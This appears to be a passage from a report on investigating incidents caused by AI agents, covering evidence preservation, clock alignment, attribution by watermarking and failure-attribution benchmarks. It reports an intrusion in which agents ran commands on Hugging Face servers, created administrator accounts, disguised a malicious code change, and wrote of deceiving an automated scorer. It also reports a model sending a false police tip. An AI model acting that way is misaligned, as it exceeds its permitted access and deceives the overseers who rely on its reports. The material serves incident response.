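In a smaller incident in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. In October, Fortune and The Business Times reported that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable. The two-month figure doesn't show how much of the delay came from detection and how much from reporting. The police had a record of the tip, but it had been marked as spam.

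### A procedure for investigators

Suppose the payment provider's list shows a $180 refund on order 4502, and the company can find no intent record for it. An investigator could proceed in five steps:

1. Preserve the records.
2. Put all the times on one clock.
3. Begin with the effects.
4. Work back through credentials to components.
5. Mark each link as verified, claimed or inferred.

The refund company should preserve evidence first, because stopping an intrusion tends to destroy it. On 20 July alone, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that its agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. The refund company should copy the logs, the disks and the login server's list of issued tokens before it rebuilds anything, and store hashes of the copies so it can later show they haven't changed. It should also ask the payment provider and the model provider to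 keep their records, which may otherwise expire within weeks. If an intruder is still active, the company can't wait for all this, but it can disconnect the machine from the network and leave the machine running. This stops most of the harm without erasing the machine's memory.

To compare clocks, the investigator needs a request and a reply that both machines logged. Let the payments server send a request at *t*₁ and get the reply at *t*₄ by its own clock, and let the provider receive the request at *t*₂ and send the reply at *t*₃ by its clock. The provider's clock is then ahead of the server's by about

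((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2

If the four times are 5.000, 3.240, 3.300 and 5.140 seconds past the minute, the result is −1.8, so the provider's clock is 1.8 seconds behind. The two messages spent 80 milliseconds in transit altogether, so the estimate can be wrong by at most 40 milliseconds. The investigator should keep the original times next to the corrected ones and record the margin of error.

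Accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion differ on when the agents first ran commands on the outside sandbox. In noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, they were doing so by 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first command to 08:30. Most likely, each company lists the earliest command it could confirm, but an incorrectly set clock could also produce such a gap.

The investigation should start from effects, such as a payment or a copied file, because other parties usually record them. If an agent falsifies its transcript, the payment provider's list of refunds stays the same. For order 4502, that list shows the amount, the time, the receiving account and the API key that authorised the refund.

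The investigator next works out who could have used that key. If only the payments server held it, the investigator looks for the token that the server accepted at that time, then for the login server's record of who requested the token, and so on back to an employee. If several components shared a credential or someone had exposed it, it is unclear who used it, and from that point the investigator has to rely on network addresses, files or matching text, as the researchers did with the 100 messages.

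Each link in the resulting chain needs a label. A link is verified if it rests on evidence that the suspected component couldn't choose. It is claimed if it rests on that component's own statement, and inferred if the investigator deduced it from matching times, names or contents. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the labels might look like this:

| Link | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Outside commands ran on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face's own platform logs | Verified |
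| The commands came from OpenAI's agents | The credentials, the hostname and the storage account | Inferred on 20 July, and well supported by the transcripts since |
| A particular agent wrote a particular message | The message on the board matches an action in the agent's transcript | Inferred, with strong support |
| The agent's name was PHASEONE10841 | The agent's own messages | Claimed |
| The command in a transcript is the one that ran | The transcript, which some agents could falsify | Claimed, unless an outside record confirms it |
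| One agent acted before another | Reconstructed times | Inferred |

The labels matter because uncertainty accumulates. If a chain contains three inferred links, each independently 90% likely to be right, the whole chain is 73% likely to be right. If an investigator reports only the final name, readers can't see that uncertainty.

### Why an agent's later explanation is weak evidence

The investigator could also ask the refund agent why it paid order 4502. The answer may be correct, but the agent usually has no memory of the run beyond the text that its software saved. If it is given the log, it writes a plausible explanation from the same record the investigator has, and it may fill gaps with guesses. The wording of the question can also influence the answer. If the company has changed the model or the prompt since the payment, the investigator is questioning a different system.

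An agent's description of its own actions may also be misleading. During the intrusion, one agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Wijk and colleagues used other AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and the agent that summarised this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Another analysis agent suggested that the intruder might have believed it had permission.

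Those analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies but aren't confident they would have detected any. They did find ordinary errors, including an agent's made-up differences between two datasets. Still, they couldn't have read more than a thousand very long transcripts by hand in the time they had, and they spent roughly $400,000 worth of API credits on the analysis. AI is useful for finding passages in a large log, as long as a person then checks the important ones against the original records.

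A company should choose the AI model it will use to analyze incidents before one happens. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

Reasoning that an agent wrote during the run is better evidence than a later explanation, though either can be false. The intruding agents often wrote openly in their reasoning that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer. Nobody could question the main model afterwards because OpenAI had shut it down.

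### Recovering the writer from the text

Sometimes the only surviving evidence is a piece of text, such as a reply to a customer that several agents helped write. Implicit execution tracing, which Nian and colleagues examined in 2026, hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing so that someone with the right keys can later tell the agents apart.

A language model produces text one token at a time, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. In a simple watermark, the software uses the agent's secret key and the preceding text to mark half of the vocabulary as favoured, then makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the count is 130 with the refund agent's key, it is more than four standard deviations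 too high, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 tries. The count for the same text with the orchestrator's key should be near 100. The detector looks for the point where the best-fitting key changes to find where one agent stopped writing and another began.

Nian and colleagues report token accuracy of 0.818 to 0.867, so about 13% to 18% of tokens are credited to the wrong agent, or 40 to 55 tokens in a 300-token reply. This accuracy is enough to suggest which agent wrote a long paragraph, but not which one wrote a particular number in it. They also report attribution of only 21.5% to 24.5% with identifiers removed. This measure isn't directly comparable to token accuracy, but the low figure suggests that attribution depends heavily on names in the record.

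The company has to install the signals before an incident, and it needs control over how the model chooses tokens, which many hosted services don't offer. The method also works much better for prose than for tool calls, because a request to refund $180 on order 4471 has almost no room for alternative wording and can hardly carry a signal. If the refund agent copies a paragraph from the orchestrator, the signal will point to the orchestrator, even though the refund agent sent the message.

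### Finding the step that caused a failure

Knowing which component acted isn't enough to tell what went wrong. Suppose the orchestrator misreads a complaint about order 4471 and passes on the number 4417. The refund agent then pays $180 on order 4417. A good log will show with certainty that the refund agent issued the payment, but the orchestrator made the mistake.

Researchers have tried to automate the search for such mistakes. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When, which contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the refund case, that is the step where the orchestrator wrote 4417.

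This definition makes scoring possible, but it can leave out later failures that the company needs to know about. The refund agent could also have prevented the payment by comparing the order number with the complaint. The benchmark would assign it no blame because its step came later, even though adding that check might be the best fix.

The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step only 14.2%. Models found the agent more often when given the whole log at once, and the step more often when they went through the log step by step. Later in 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict*, by West, Weng and colleagues, reported a large improvement. In their method, the model suggests a hidden cause, proposes a small correction, and predicts whether the run would then have succeeded. It found the right step in 47.5% of logs from automatically generated systems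 and 29.3% of those from hand-built systems. Models have become much more capable since then, so these scores probably understate what is possible now.

Even so, an investigator should treat the result as a suggestion about where to look. The benchmark's logs name the agent at every step, but a real log may have gaps or false names. The model also only predicts what a correction would have done. A company can often test the prediction by rerunning the case with the corrected order number, just as it can test for prompt injection by rerunning a case without the suspicious passage.

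Causes can also lie outside the agents. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks had more reason to look for another way to pass. OpenAI also blames messages from other agents and the models' training in persistence. Even a log that perfectly identified all 700 attackers would not have contained any of these explanations.

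The investigators don't fully agree on what the agents wanted. Hugging Face concluded that they came to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Either aim could have led them to the same five datasets, so Hugging Face's record of what they opened can't show which aim they had.
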